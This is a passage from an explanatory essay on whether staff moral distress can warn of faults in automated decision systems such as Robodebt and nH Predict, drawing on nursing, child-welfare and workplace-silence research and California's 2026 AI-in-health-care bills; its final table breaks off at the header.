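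The appeals also concern the insurer's decision to stop paying, whereas nH Predict estimates length of stay. A physician can decide badly despite a reasonable estimate or rightly ignore a bad one, so appeals don't directly test the estimates. Repeated denials complicate the count further. Gloria Bent won two appeals over her husband's care after brain surgery, then lost the third within days. He went home with a fever, and by the next morning he could not recognise her. He spent three weeks in hospital with bacterial meningitis. A count of appeals would treat the third denial as correct, although it may have been the worst of the three decisions.

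The dispute over Robodebt's accuracy involved a similar mistake. The department revealed that about 80 percent of its initial letters in the second half of 2016 had led to a debt, and critics described the remaining 20 percent as an error rate. But many of the debts in the 80 percent came from income averaging and could have been false.

To find nH Predict's error rate, independent clinicians would have to review a random sample of decisions, including those that patients never challenged. The company did not tell STAT of any peer-reviewed study that had compared the predictions with patients' outcomes. The number of successful appeals and complaints from staff are still good reasons to investigate. But naviHealth's managers treated appeals partly as a performance problem. Lynch said a supervisor told her that she had too many and asked whether she was finding out why patients appealed.

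### What kind of fault did staff notice?

Robodebt mainly had a faulty target, because average pay is a poor estimate of what someone earned in a particular fortnight. It also had some faulty outputs. For example, the software sometimes failed to match an employer's name and counted the same earnings twice. Better programming could have fixed such errors, but the student in the example would still have received a bill for A$2,860.

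For some senior officials, the scheme's purpose was also faulty. The Commission concluded that Campbell knew the Cabinet proposal was misleading and stayed silent, knowing that the government could not make the promised savings without averaging. The employees complained about all these faults. Taylor objected that the process lacked essential information, and others said that it was illegal.

nH Predict also appears to have had a faulty target. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies algorithmic bias, points out that people leave nursing homes for reasons other than recovery, such as running out of money. A system that learns from past stays will therefore learn partly what people could afford. Even a perfect estimate of the average stay would be a bad deadline, since patients who are sicker than average need longer.

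The 1 percent target also made the predictions partly self-fulfilling, as in the imagined home care system. An engineer who compared predicted stays with actual ones might have concluded that the algorithm was improving just when case managers were most troubled by it. This is the clearest example in either case of a problem that staff could see but an ordinary technical test would miss.

UnitedHealth and the plaintiffs disagree about whether naviHealth also had a faulty purpose. UnitedHealth says it wants patients to get the care they need and recover at home where possible, while the plaintiffs accuse it of unlawfully denying care.

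### The problem of choosing only known failures

Both cases are well known because journalists, courts or a public inquiry found serious harm. Investigators then looked for staff who had objected, and found them. If staff objected just as often to systems that worked well, few people would hear about it.

Robodebt and naviHealth cannot establish how well staff distress predicts faults, because that also depends on how often staff object to sound systems. In a hypothetical group of 100 automated systems, 10 are seriously faulty, and staff object to 9 of those and to 45 of the 90 sound ones. Someone who studied only the failures would find objections in 90 percent of cases and might conclude that distress was an excellent warning. But only 9 of the 54 systems that staff objected to, or about 17 percent, would be faulty. If staff objected to only 9 of the sound systems, that share would rise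 to half.

In a fair test, researchers would choose systems without knowing how they turned out, record what staff said in the first year, and then have independent reviewers judge each system. The most informative cases would be sound systems that upset their staff and harmful ones that did not.

Some of the objections at naviHealth may have been mistaken. Nursing homes had sometimes kept patients longer than necessary because they earned more that way, and most people would rather recover at home, where they are less likely to catch an infection. One former care coordinator supported the algorithm for these reasons. A therapist could sincerely feel a patient needed another week in a nursing home when he would have done just as well at home. Staff said they often didn't learn what happened to patients after discharge, so they could not check how many of their objections were right.

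Some people involved in Robodebt seem to have been untroubled. Two of the officials who developed the idea said they saw no conflict between averaging and the law, and the senior officers Preston described were not visibly upset. The whistleblower wrote that some compliance officers had come to accept that they were powerless. Someone who interviewed only these people in 2017 might have concluded that the scheme was fine.

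Better evidence comes from how the same workers felt before and after a change. Centrelink staff had chased debts and faced angry people for years before Robodebt. The employee who resigned over it had previously been able to brush off abuse, feeling "assured in my actions". A former naviHealth reviewer who felt she had to follow the algorithm over her own judgement said this was very different from before the takeover. If these workers simply disliked debt collection or computer predictions, they should have been just as unhappy before.

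Some of the distress may have had other causes, since Robodebt also brought heavier workloads and more abuse from callers, and the takeover changed much about how naviHealth managed its staff. Most of these accounts also come from people who already knew the outcome, and they could easily remember having been more certain than they were. The most reliable evidence is therefore what staff wrote at the time, such as Taylor's email and the naviHealth messages from 2021.

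Those records are also some evidence against the department's suggestion that staff simply disliked new technology, because the complaints were about specific problems. Taylor objected that the department no longer gathered information it had once checked, and the naviHealth staff objected that patients on intravenous antibiotics were losing their funding. Anyone with access to the files could have checked both complaints within days.

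## How reliable would distress be as a warning?

A large organisation might receive hundreds of distress reports a year, too many to check quickly, and some would be mistaken. How far it can rely on them depends on three numbers. *Sensitivity* is the share of faulty decisions that operators report. The *false alarm rate* is the share of sound decisions that they report. *Predictive value* is the share of reports that concern a real fault. Researchers have not yet measured these for moral distress about AI decisions, so the example below uses invented figures to show how they interact.

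### An invented example

Suppose a benefits agency's system makes 2,000 types of decision. A type is a rule applied to one kind of case, such as suspending payments to anyone whose name matches a wage record. Of these types, 100 (5 percent) are faulty and 1,900 are sound. One operator handles all 2,000 types. She feels distress at 40 percent of the faulty types and 5 percent of the sound ones, and she reports it every time.

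She therefore reports 40 faulty types and 95 sound ones (0.05 × 1,900). The predictive value of a report is 40 / (40 + 95), or about 30 percent.

Although she is eight times as likely to object to a faulty type as to a sound one, most of her reports are mistaken because there are nineteen sound types for every faulty one. Her reports are still useful, since an investigator who followed them up would find a fault about six times as often as one who picked types at random.

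The result depends heavily on how common faults are. If 20 percent of the types were faulty, the same operator's reports would be right 67 percent of the time, but if only 1 percent were, they would be right about 7 percent of the time. As an agency improves its system, it should therefore expect a larger share of its staff's objections to be wrong, even if the staff are as perceptive as ever.

Suppose three such operators judge every type independently, and the agency investigates only when at least two of them report it. If each operator reports with probability *p*, the chance that at least two do is 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³. The first term is the chance that exactly two report, and the second is the chance that all three do. This gives 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352 for a faulty type and 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725 for a sound one. The agency catches slightly fewer faults than it would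 with one operator, but it has far fewer false alarms, and the predictive value rises to about 72 percent.

| When the agency investigates | Faulty types it investigates (of 100) | Sound types it investigates (of 1,900) | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operator reports | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| At least two of three independent operators report | 35.2 | 13.8 | 72% |
| At least two of three report, but they always copy one another | 40 | 95 | 30% |
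| One operator reports, after suppression of four in five reports | 8 | 19 | 30% |
| At least two of three independent operators report, after the same suppression | 1.82 | 0.57 | 76% |

### When reports echo one another or go missing

The 72 percent figure holds only if the operators form their views independently. If two of them always adopt the third's opinion, their three reports carry no more information than one, and the predictive value falls back to 30 percent. If the operators copy one another on half of the types and judge the rest independently, the predictive value is only 41 percent.

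Operators can raise the same objections without talking to one another. Three officers who learned the same mistaken rule in training will object to the same sound decisions, and their agreement will look like confirmation that the decisions are wrong.

Suppose instead that fear or a sense of futility leads each independent operator to suppress four in five of her reports, whether or not they are well founded. She now reports 8 percent of faulty types and 1 percent of sound ones. A single report is as predictive as before, because true and false reports have fallen by the same proportion. But the two-of-three rule now catches only about 2 percent of the faults, down from 35 percent, because two operators rarely report the same type. An agency would do better to investigate when any of the three operators reports a type, which would catch 22 percent of the faults with a predictive value of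 28 percent.

Suppression also makes silence less reassuring. If all three operators stay silent about a type, the chance that it is faulty drops from 5 percent to 1.3 percent without suppression, but only to 4.1 percent with it.

In practice, suppression is unlikely to affect true and false reports equally. Staff who speak up only when they are certain may hold back a larger share of mistaken reports than of well-founded ones, which would make each remaining report more reliable. But managers might punish people most severely for exposing unlawful practices. If that removed 90 percent of well-founded reports and 80 percent of mistaken ones, the predictive value of a single report would fall to 17 percent.

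### What nurses' worry predicts

The best real figures are about clinical worry, a nurse's sense that a patient is getting sicker. Worry is a prediction about the patient's body that others can often check within a day, whereas moral distress involves a judgement that a decision is wrong. Research on worry can therefore show how well nurses notice things that instruments miss, but not how often their moral judgements are correct.

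Many hospitals already let nurses call for help because they are worried, even if the patient's measurements look normal. *When Nurses Worry* (Byrne, Massey and colleagues, 2025) points out that the meaning of "worry" is not always clear. A 2015 review, *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, found that nurses often described worry before vital signs changed. But all of its evidence was retrospective, and a nurse who knows that a patient collapsed may remember being more worried than she was.

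In *The fifth vital sign?*, Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem by recording worry as it happened. Nurses on four units at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital, scored their worry about each patient from 0 to 4 at the start of every shift and updated the score when it changed. Over 31,159 patient-shifts, the nurses identified 492 possible deteriorations. Three reviewers examined each case without knowing the nurse's score, and in 380 cases (77 percent) at least two agreed the patient had been deteriorating. The reviewers confirmed 68 percent of the cases from nurses in their first year and 79 percent of those from more experienced nurses.

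A predictive value of 77 percent is much better than the invented operator's 30 percent, but it depends on what counts as a correct warning. The figure is far lower if a warning is correct only when the patient goes to intensive care within 24 hours. On an average day, 0.15 percent of patients were transferred. The risk was 2.6 percent after a worry score of 3 or 4, and 5.8 percent after a score of 4, the highest on the scale.

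These nurses were better at telling cases apart than the invented operator. Scores of 3 or 4 were 17.8 times as common before a transfer as otherwise, compared with 8 times for the operator. The predictive value was low because transfers are rare. The worry may also have caused some transfers, since nurses who raised a score to 3 or 4 nearly always called a doctor or other provider.

For 611 patient-shifts, a senior nurse separately scored the same patient. The two nurses agreed 93 percent of the time on whether the patient was deteriorating, but we can't learn much from that about how often a second nurse would confirm the first one's alarm, which matters for a rule that requires two reports. Nurses thought that only a few percent of patients were deteriorating, and two people who each picked 4 percent of patients at random would agree about 92 percent of the time, mostly about patients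 neither had picked.

### The CONCERN trial

Nurses who are worried about a patient tend to check on them more often and write more notes. The CONCERN Early Warning System uses machine learning to detect these patterns and gives the whole care team an hourly risk score for each patient. *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, the protocol for the system's trial, describes these patterns as signs of increased surveillance. Nurses do not have to fill in a worry score or tell anyone they are concerned.

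In a trial published in Nature Medicine in April 2025, researchers randomly assigned 74 hospital units in two American health systems to use CONCERN or continue with usual care. The trial covered about 60,000 admissions over a year. According to NEJM Journal Watch, 0.55 percent of patients died in hospital in the CONCERN units, compared with 0.95 percent in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. AMIA, an American medical informatics association, reports a 35.6 percent reduction in the risk of death. The raw death rates imply a larger reduction of 42 percent, probably because the researchers adjusted the reported figure for differences between the groups.

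Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* adds that CONCERN detected deterioration nearly two days earlier than traditional methods, and that its patients were about 25 percent more likely to go to intensive care. Earlier transfers may have saved some of these patients, so the increase is not necessarily bad. The university also announced that stays were more than half a day shorter. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, cite a later correction to the trial that puts the reduction at about 4 percent.

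Nurses in both groups could notice that a patient looked wrong and write it down. In the CONCERN units, software also showed the nurses' concern to people who could act on it. The trial therefore gives some support to the idea that front-line knowledge often goes unused, but it tested the whole system and cannot separate the value of the nurses' observations from the value of an hourly reminder.

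Other warning systems have been less successful. Yin and colleagues pooled randomised trials of software that predicts deterioration and found no clear effect on deaths (odds ratio 1.22, 95 percent interval 0.61 to 2.31, where 1 means no difference). The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large benefit or serious harm. The pool did not include CONCERN, which had also covered intensive care units. Yin and colleagues suggest that an accurate prediction may not help if nobody is responsible for responding, or if clinicians already know that the patient is ill. Similarly, a correct distress report could fail to help if it reached nobody with the authority to act.

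### When two clinicians think care is excessive

A European and American study of intensive care comes closer to moral judgement, and it also uses a two-reporter rule. For 28 days in 2014, doctors and nurses in 68 units answered a daily anonymous questionnaire about whether each of their patients was receiving disproportionate care. Care counted as excessive if it no longer made sense given the patient's expected survival or quality of life, or if it went against the wishes of the patient or family. *Coaching doctors to improve ethical decision-making in adult hospitalised patients*, the protocol for a later trial, notes that excessive treatment may cause moral distress in clinicians, as it did in the nurses Jameton taught.

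*Outcomes of ICU patients with and without perceptions of excessive care* (Benoit, van der Zee and colleagues, 2021) reports that when at least two clinicians had judged a patient's care excessive, 7.3 percent of patients were alive and at home with a good quality of life a year later, compared with 45.4 percent of the other patients.

Benoit and colleagues also analysed 1,641 patients from 56 of the units. At least one clinician thought the care was excessive for 334 of them, and at least two did for 160. The clinicians were clearly noticing something real, but the one-year figures group patients who had one report with those who had none, so they don't show how much worse patients did with two reports than with one. Colleagues on the same unit also talk to one another, so their judgements may not have been independent.

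Benoit and colleagues could not rule out a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which clinicians treat a patient less intensively because they expect the patient to do badly. A bad outcome also does not prove that the care was wrong, since a patient with a 7 percent chance of getting home may reasonably want to take that chance.

The two-reporter rule also misses most patients who do badly. If it flags 10 percent of patients, these figures imply that it flags only about 16 percent of those who die, remain in care or have a poor quality of life. Many of the others probably received appropriate treatment that did not work.

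### Does moral distress track harm to patients?

If moral distress were a good warning of harm, nurses with more of it should tend to work where patients receive worse care. The evidence that they do is weak and inconsistent.

In a study included in the 2016 review *Integrating teamwork, clinician occupational well-being and patient safety*, moral distress was associated with errors in transcribing prescriptions (*r* = 0.20) and communicating with physicians (*r* = 0.24), but not with packaging or pharmacy errors. It accounted for about 4 percent of the variation in transcription errors and 6 percent in communication errors. This pattern makes some sense, because nurses are more involved in transcription and communication than in packaging. But the study tested several kinds of error, and one of the two positive results only just reached statistical significance.

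*The effect of moral distress experienced by intensive care nurses*, a 2026 study at one hospital, found no significant relationship between nurses' moral distress and either their approach to end-of-life care or how they perceived their own caring behaviour. It cites Safari, MohammadPour and colleagues (2024), in *The relationship between moral distress and clinical care quality among nurses*, as another null result. However, the summary of that paper reports a significant relationship between how often 252 Iranian nurses experienced moral distress and the quality of their care. A count of positive and negative studies could therefore be wrong unless it is checked against the original papers.

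Even a strong correlation between distress and poor care could arise because distressed nurses make more mistakes, or because nurses become distressed when they see patients go without care. *Missed nursing care and its causes and effects on moral distress*, a study in neonatal intensive care, treats distress as a result of missed care. Distress can work as a warning only if poor care causes it, and surveys that measure both at the same time cannot show whether it does.

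The most useful study would compare hospital units to see whether those with more moral distress later harm more patients. The 2016 review describes a similar study of burnout. Among 3,052 staff in 74 Swiss intensive care units, higher burnout was associated with slightly higher mortality (odds ratio 1.06) but not with longer stays. But burnout is different from moral distress, and staff may burn out because many of their patients die.

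General distress scores would also trigger warnings too often. In *Moral distress and associated factors among nurses working in public hospitals*, 73.1 percent of 349 Ethiopian nurses had high moral distress. The study lists earlier estimates from 24.3 percent in Iran to 83.7 percent elsewhere in Ethiopia. When about three-quarters of nurses score high, their scores cannot identify one piece of software as the problem. None of these studies examined reports about particular decisions, which might be either more or less accurate than general scores.

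### What could cause false alarms?

A report of distress can be a false alarm about an AI system and still point to a real problem elsewhere, most obviously understaffing. *The relationship between moral distress, ethical climate, and attitudes towards care*, another study of neonatal nurses, lists staff shortages among the causes of moral distress. Shortages also lead to worse care. The study of missed neonatal care cites a finding that nurses with more than three babies were 2.5 times as likely to miss some of the babies' care. A nurse who reports distress about an alert on such a shift may really be upset that she had to leave another baby to answer it.

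To find out, the hospital could compare reports about the same type of alert on well-staffed and badly staffed shifts. If the objections disappear when there are enough nurses, staffing is the more likely cause. Similar objections to decisions that involved no software would also suggest staffing. But the software's design may be partly at fault if its designers assumed that a nurse would always be free to respond.

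Alert fatigue is harder to separate from moral distress, because the nurses in Timișoara who reported more of one to Clej and colleagues also tended to report more of the other. A tired nurse is likely to complain about the number of alerts and dismiss good and bad ones alike, while a nurse with a moral objection should be able to name a patient and explain what was wrong. The hospital could check whether reports increase with the number of alerts in a shift, or cut the least useful alerts for a month and see which complaints remain. Complaints about volume deserve attention too, because constant needless interruptions are also a fault in the system's output.

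An operator might object to a system because she fears it will replace her. Her objections would then probably begin before she had used it, increase after news of redundancies, and apply as much to its good decisions as to its bad ones. An employer could easily abuse this explanation, as the Australian department arguably did when it dismissed complaints about Robodebt as dislike of technology. An operator who fears for her job can still be right about a file, so her fear doesn't justify leaving the file unread.

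Finally, some operators may distrust a system that makes better decisions than they do, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports that people may still prefer human judgement when they have clear evidence that an algorithm is more accurate. They rely on it less after seeing it repeat a mistake, and are more willing to use it if they have some control over it.

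A blind comparison could show whether operators object to decisions only because they come from software. The organisation would give operators a mixture of decisions by the system and by experienced colleagues, without saying which were which, and check whether they still objected to the system's. Independent reviewers could also follow up the cases to see whether the objections were right. Follow-up works well for predictions, such as whether a patient will deteriorate, but outcomes alone don't show whether a policy is fair.

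### When staff reject good advice

An operator may feel much the same when rejecting good advice as when catching an error. Some of the patients CONCERN flags early presumably still look well, so even a careful nurse could wrongly dismiss a high score for one of them.

Records of real overrides exist in child welfare, although the workers were not clinicians. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide which reports of suspected child abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, a tool gave them a risk score from 1 to 20. The highest-risk cases also carried a "mandatory" flag, which workers could override only with a supervisor's approval. The county later discovered that a glitch had fed the tool wrong information about some families. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and looked at what the workers had done.

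The workers often noticed that something was wrong. They overrode 34 percent of all mandatory flags but 43 percent of those that should not have appeared. They were even better at spotting scores that were too low. When the tool displayed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of the cases that should have scored higher, compared with about 30 percent of the rest. Social workers' visits to the families supported these choices. More than half of the investigated families with scores that were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15 percent of the other investigated families.

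The workers could still see the original records and had learned to do the job without the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues caution that people who start after such a tool is introduced may not do as well.

But the workers also declined to investigate about 29 percent of the cases that a correctly calculated score would have flagged. Some of these decisions were probably sensible, because the caller may have given reassuring details and the county cannot investigate everyone. Others were probably mistakes, and the published figures do not separate the two. Overrides can also reflect prejudice. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research finding that Kentucky judges making bail decisions overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

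If Allegheny's workers also overrode about 29 percent of the correct flags, they were only about one and a half times as likely to override a wrong flag as a correct one. At that ratio, in a system where 5 percent of all flags were wrong, about 7 percent of the overridden flags would be wrong. But workers can override a flag without feeling distress, and may do so for many ordinary reasons. Distress reports could be more informative if people file them only when a decision seriously troubles them, but researchers would have to collect and check some reports to find out.

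## What keeps the distress from reaching people who could act?

Suppose a hospital's software recommends discharging a man whose test results are good but who lives alone and cannot reach the toilet without help. The nurse who has to arrange the discharge thinks it is wrong. Her objection can change the software only if she voices it, her manager passes it on, and someone with authority over the software treats it as evidence of a fault. Many objections never get that far. Most research on why this happens covers workplace concerns in general, so it applies to AI only by analogy.

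### Why workers keep quiet

For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 full-time employees in fields such as finance, consulting and advertising. Thirty-four of them (85 percent) had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss, and only about half generally felt comfortable speaking up. Some could discuss their own tasks but not wider problems with the organisation. The nurse might likewise find it easier to ask for one more night for this patient than to say that the discharge software is at fault. If she gets the extra night, the man is safe for now, but the software will make the same recommendation about the next patient like him.

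According to NYU Stern's *Professor Frances Milliken and Professor Elizabeth Morrison's joint research on employee silence* (2015), the reason employees gave most often for staying silent was fear that others would see them as negative, which could damage relationships they valued. One man in information systems had raised a concern about company policies and was told to shut up and that he was becoming a troublemaker. He could not risk his job, so he became what he called a "yes man". The third most common reason was the belief that speaking up would make no difference.

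These interviews don't measure what share of their concerns people withhold, because one occasion was enough for someone to be counted among the 34. The participants were all part-time MBA students who had volunteered for a study of speaking up.

Silence can also spread. In Morrison and Milliken's 2000 model, staff watch and talk to one another and come to share the belief that speaking up is dangerous or futile. A whole ward could fall silent after a manager punished one nurse for speaking up. Morrison and Milliken also suggested that silence may spread from one subject to others, so a hospital that punished complaints about staffing might stop hearing about problems with its software too. NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence* cites a survey of 845 line managers in which only 29 percent of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged people to express opinions openly.

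England's National Health Service runs a much larger staff survey. In 2025, 28.9 percent of respondents, more than 200,000 people, did not agree that they would feel secure raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice, according to the charity Patient Safety Learning. Some of them neither agreed nor disagreed, so not all of them expected punishment.

Even more staff doubted that speaking up would achieve anything. Health Business' *NHS Staff Survey results published* reports that 60.29 percent felt safe to speak up about anything that concerned them, but only 47.59 percent were confident that their organisation would address it. Both figures had fallen since the previous year. At least one in eight staff therefore felt safe to speak up but were not confident that their organisation would act. The National Guardian's Office, which promotes speaking up in the health service, calls this difference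 an "action gap" in *Speaking up in healthcare* (2025) and warns that it can lead to disillusionment. A ban on retaliation might reassure staff who are afraid to speak up, but it would do little for those who think nobody will act on their reports.

### How moral objections become technical ones

Nurses who do speak up may leave out their moral concerns. In *The Moral Muteness of Managers* (1989), Frederick Bird and James Waters describe managers as reluctant to discuss business in ethical terms, even when they are acting for moral reasons. Many see moral talk as a threat to harmony, to their effectiveness and to their image as powerful people. Bird and Waters say this reluctance has several harmful effects, including stress for the managers themselves and the neglect of abuses. Nurses may talk about right and wrong more freely than managers do, but to get a response they have to write something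 that managers will accept.

The nurse believes that the hospital is abandoning a man who cannot look after himself, but she might write that the discharge tool "may increase readmissions" because the hospital tracks readmissions. The software team could then find that readmissions have not risen and close the complaint. Their finding would be accurate, but a man can spend a week in misery at home without being readmitted.

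Technical language does little harm when the system's output is faulty. If the software has confused two patients, "record-matching error" is a better description than "injustice" and will reach the right team sooner. But when the system's purpose is faulty, technical language can leave out the whole objection. The imagined insurer's model for refusing valid claims succeeds financially, so a reviewer who avoids moral language has almost nothing to complain about.

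### What managers do with a report

Psychologists call people's general reluctance to deliver bad news the "mum effect". Milliken and colleagues cite several studies in which subordinates played down negative information when they reported to superiors. The nurse's manager also reports to a superior. If reports must go through three managers and each passes on half of those they receive, one in eight will reach the top, and it may be milder than what the nurse wrote.

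Performance targets give managers another reason to hold back reports. At naviHealth, case managers had to keep patients' stays close to the algorithm's predictions, so a justified exception counted against them as much as a careless one. When workers have a target like this to meet, their objections can look like excuses. Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at Kaiser Permanente, told Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, that she had struggled with technology meant to score her empathy because she has a hoarse voice. A worker in this position has a specific and plausible complaint, but she would also benefit from a better score, so a manager can easily discount what she says.

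Managers may also reply that the system is working as intended, which is often true. If the hospital asked for software that predicts whether a patient is medically stable, and the man is stable, then the software has worked as intended. The fault is in the target, because a stable patient may still be unable to cope at home. A technician who tests the software against its specification will not find this fault, and the nurse's manager may sincerely believe that the test has resolved the nurse's concern. Even a manager who sees the problem probably lacks the authority to change the target, so she has to report the problem to someone who may have chosen that target.

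### Counselling and resilience training

Some organisations respond to distress by trying to help the distressed person. *Mapping the conceptualisation, contributing factors and interventions of moral distress* (Jepkosgei, Oluoch and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 30 papers on health workers in Africa. The papers commonly presented moral distress as an individual psychological burden, although they attributed it mainly to organisational causes, such as staff shortages and inadequate resources. They recommended counselling, debriefing, ethics committees and better staffing, but health services had rarely introduced these measures, and researchers had rarely evaluated them. Workers instead relied on colleagues, prayer and improvisation.

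Counselling may well help the nurse, but her counsellor has to keep what she says private. Employers usually receive only summary figures from a counselling service, such as how many people used it and whether their problems concerned work or home. Twenty nurses could describe the same discharge software to their counsellors, and the hospital would learn only that work stress had increased. If counsellors broke confidentiality, fewer nurses would seek help. A counsellor could instead encourage the nurse to file a separate report about the software, in which she could say as much or as little about her feelings as she likes.

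Resilience training teaches people to cope with stress, and the evidence that it works is weak. A Cochrane review by Angela Kunzler and colleagues (2020) covered 44 randomised trials, mostly among health workers. Trained participants reported somewhat more resilience and less stress soon afterwards, but the reviewers had very low certainty in these results. William Fleming (2024) used survey data from 46,336 workers at 233 British organisations to compare colleagues within the same organisation. Participants in resilience training, mindfulness classes and similar programmes were no better off than colleagues who had not taken part. Stressed people may be more likely to sign up, which could hide a real benefit.

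Changing the work itself may help staff more than offering them a course. Maria Panagioti and colleagues (2017) pooled controlled studies of programmes to reduce burnout among physicians. Programmes that changed the organisation, for example its schedules or workloads, reduced burnout by an average of 0.45 standard deviations, compared with 0.18 for those aimed at individual physicians. The studies measured burnout, not moral distress, and a lighter workload would not correct the discharge software's target. Still, the comparison gives reason to doubt that an employer that only offers a course has done its best for staff.

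These studies measured how workers felt. A course could make nurses feel better while the hospital went on discharging patients who could not cope, and if calmer nurses filed fewer reports, the course would have suppressed evidence of the problem. Whether this happens is unknown. Training could also lead to more complaints, because a nurse who feels less overwhelmed may have more energy to pursue one. The risk of suppressing evidence is greatest when a manager sends a nurse on a course instead of looking into what upset her.

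### When the most troubled staff leave

A nurse who has complained without result may resign. Jepkosgei and colleagues cite research, mostly from rich countries, that links moral distress to staff turnover. These departures can make a hospital's distress figures look better. In the analysis of 653 surveys, moral distress scores averaged 168 among staff considering leaving and 94 among other staff. If 30 nurses in a department of 100 score 168 and the rest score 94, the department's average is about 116. If those 30 leave and their replacements score 94, the average falls by 19 percent, even though the software has not changed.

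Some people who consider leaving can't afford to, so the real fall would probably be smaller. A hospital could check for this by following the same nurses over time, or by comparing the last scores of those who left with the scores of those who stayed.

When experienced nurses leave, they also take knowledge with them. A nurse who planned discharges before the software arrived can remember asking patients who would help them at home. Her replacement may never have worked without the software, and may take its recommendations for ordinary practice. Organisations can neglect even very public lessons. ANU's *Making sense of Robodebt’s failures is key to cultural reform* reports that 50 of Australia's 113 public service agencies told their staff nothing about Robodebt in the six months after the royal commission's report.

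### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Elish describes operators who take the blame for failures they had little control over as being in a "moral crumple zone". This zone protects the technology and the organisation behind it, whereas a car's crumple zone protects the people inside.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but the operators thought it had closed because of a light on the control panel, which showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Early accounts put much of the blame on the operators. Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to fly by hand, which they had seldom practised at that altitude. The pilots made serious mistakes, but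 Elish criticizes public discussion for concentrating on those mistakes and paying less attention to how automation had contributed to them.

AI can put clinicians in a similar position. The California Assembly's *Assembly Third Reading* (2026), an analysis written for legislators, describes a 2023 experiment in which clinicians diagnosed lung and heart conditions from X-rays. They were right 73 percent of the time without help and 76 to 78 percent with a good AI model. Their accuracy fell to 62 percent with a systematically biased model, and explanations of how the AI had reached its answer did not solve the problem. A hospital that blamed a clinician for missing the biased model's errors would be blaming her for mistakes the model had made more likely.

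The risk of blame gives operators a good reason not to file distress reports. Such a report is written proof that the nurse thought a discharge was wrong and arranged it anyway. If the man falls at home, his family's lawyers or the hospital could use the report against her. If she refuses the discharge and he catches an infection on the ward, she may be blamed for that instead. Managers who have found someone to blame may also end an investigation before examining the software.

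### California's two bills

In 2026 California's legislature passed two bills on disagreements between clinicians and AI. On 30 September Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 2575, which would have protected staff who override AI, and signed AB 1979, which requires health care providers to preserve clinicians' professional judgement.

The June version of the first bill, California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2575* (2026), would have prohibited employers from retaliating against workers who provide direct patient care "based solely" on their override of an AI system or their reliance on it. A worker could have complained to the Labor Commissioner, the state official who enforces employment law. The bill also addressed the moral crumple zone by preventing a hospital or developer sued over harm from an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that a clinician's failure to override it was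 the true cause. The hospital or developer could still have argued that the clinician was partly at fault.

The bill's author, Assemblymember Liz Ortega, argued that employers press health workers to defer to systems that may be opaque or wrong, and that the workers then risk blame for following bad advice. National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills* makes the same case, calling nurses "the last line of defense" for patients and accusing employers of wanting them to stay quiet when machines overrule them. The union also wanted to stop companies from using health workers as scapegoats in court.

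Hospitals replied that the worker may be wrong. In the California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), a coalition objected that under the bill staff could override a system without review or supervision, and that a hospital would risk liability if it responded to a clinician's error with peer review or discipline. The association's talking points, *Urge Senators to Oppose Assembly Bill 2575* (2026), give the example of a clinician who wrongly overrides an accurate safety alert and harms a patient. Clinicians were on both sides, as the opponents included the California Medical Association, which represents physicians.

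The hospitals overstated what the June version would have done, though their concern is reasonable because some overrides are mistakes. It banned retaliation only when the override was the sole reason, and it still required workers to meet the usual standard of care. A hospital could apparently have disciplined a nurse for poor care. If she had replied that the real reason was the override, someone would have had to decide whether overriding the system was good care.

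Newsom objected to having the Labor Commissioner judge overrides. His veto message said the bill would make the commissioner decide questions about clinical standards beyond the office's expertise, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), an essay by Azra Bihorac. The message did not mention the clause on liability. Legislators could try to meet his objection by having a clinical panel advise the commissioner.

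Cost was another issue during the debate. The state expected enforcement of the retaliation ban to cost the Labor Commissioner more than $300,000 a year. The University of California estimated its own costs at about $30 million a year, mostly because an earlier version of the bill required hospitals to give staff detailed information about every system. Protecting people who override AI would have been a small part of the expense.

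From 1 January 2027, California's AB 1979 will require health facilities, clinics and medical practices to take reasonable steps to ensure that licensed clinicians retain their independent judgement when AI informs a patient's care. The law will also bar these organisations from letting AI independently perform work that legally requires a licence (Reed Smith, *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*). The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) lists these protections under the heading "Empowering doctors to make the final call".

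An earlier version of California's AB 1979 would have required facilities to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on an AI system's output. Legislators deleted this requirement but kept the duty to take reasonable steps, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026). A nurse could cite the new law if her hospital made it impossible to question a discharge, but Bihorac notes that the proposed protections for clinicians who disagree with an algorithm did not become law. AB 1979 also does nothing for benefits officers, and it does not list insurers among the organisations that must preserve professional judgement.

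Another law Newsom signed the same day prohibits employers from relying only on AI to discipline or dismiss someone. It may prevent automatic firings, but it protects workers less if they keep missing an algorithm's targets, because a manager could review their records and dismiss them for the same reason. Johnson reports that unions got seven of the nine AI bills they wanted that year, but their leader, Lorena Gonzalez, said there was still work to do on health care.

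### What whistleblower law covers

After the veto, older laws still give Californian nurses some protection when they report problems. These laws differ in whom they protect and what the report has to be about.

| Law | Whom it protects | What the report must be about |
|---|---|---|
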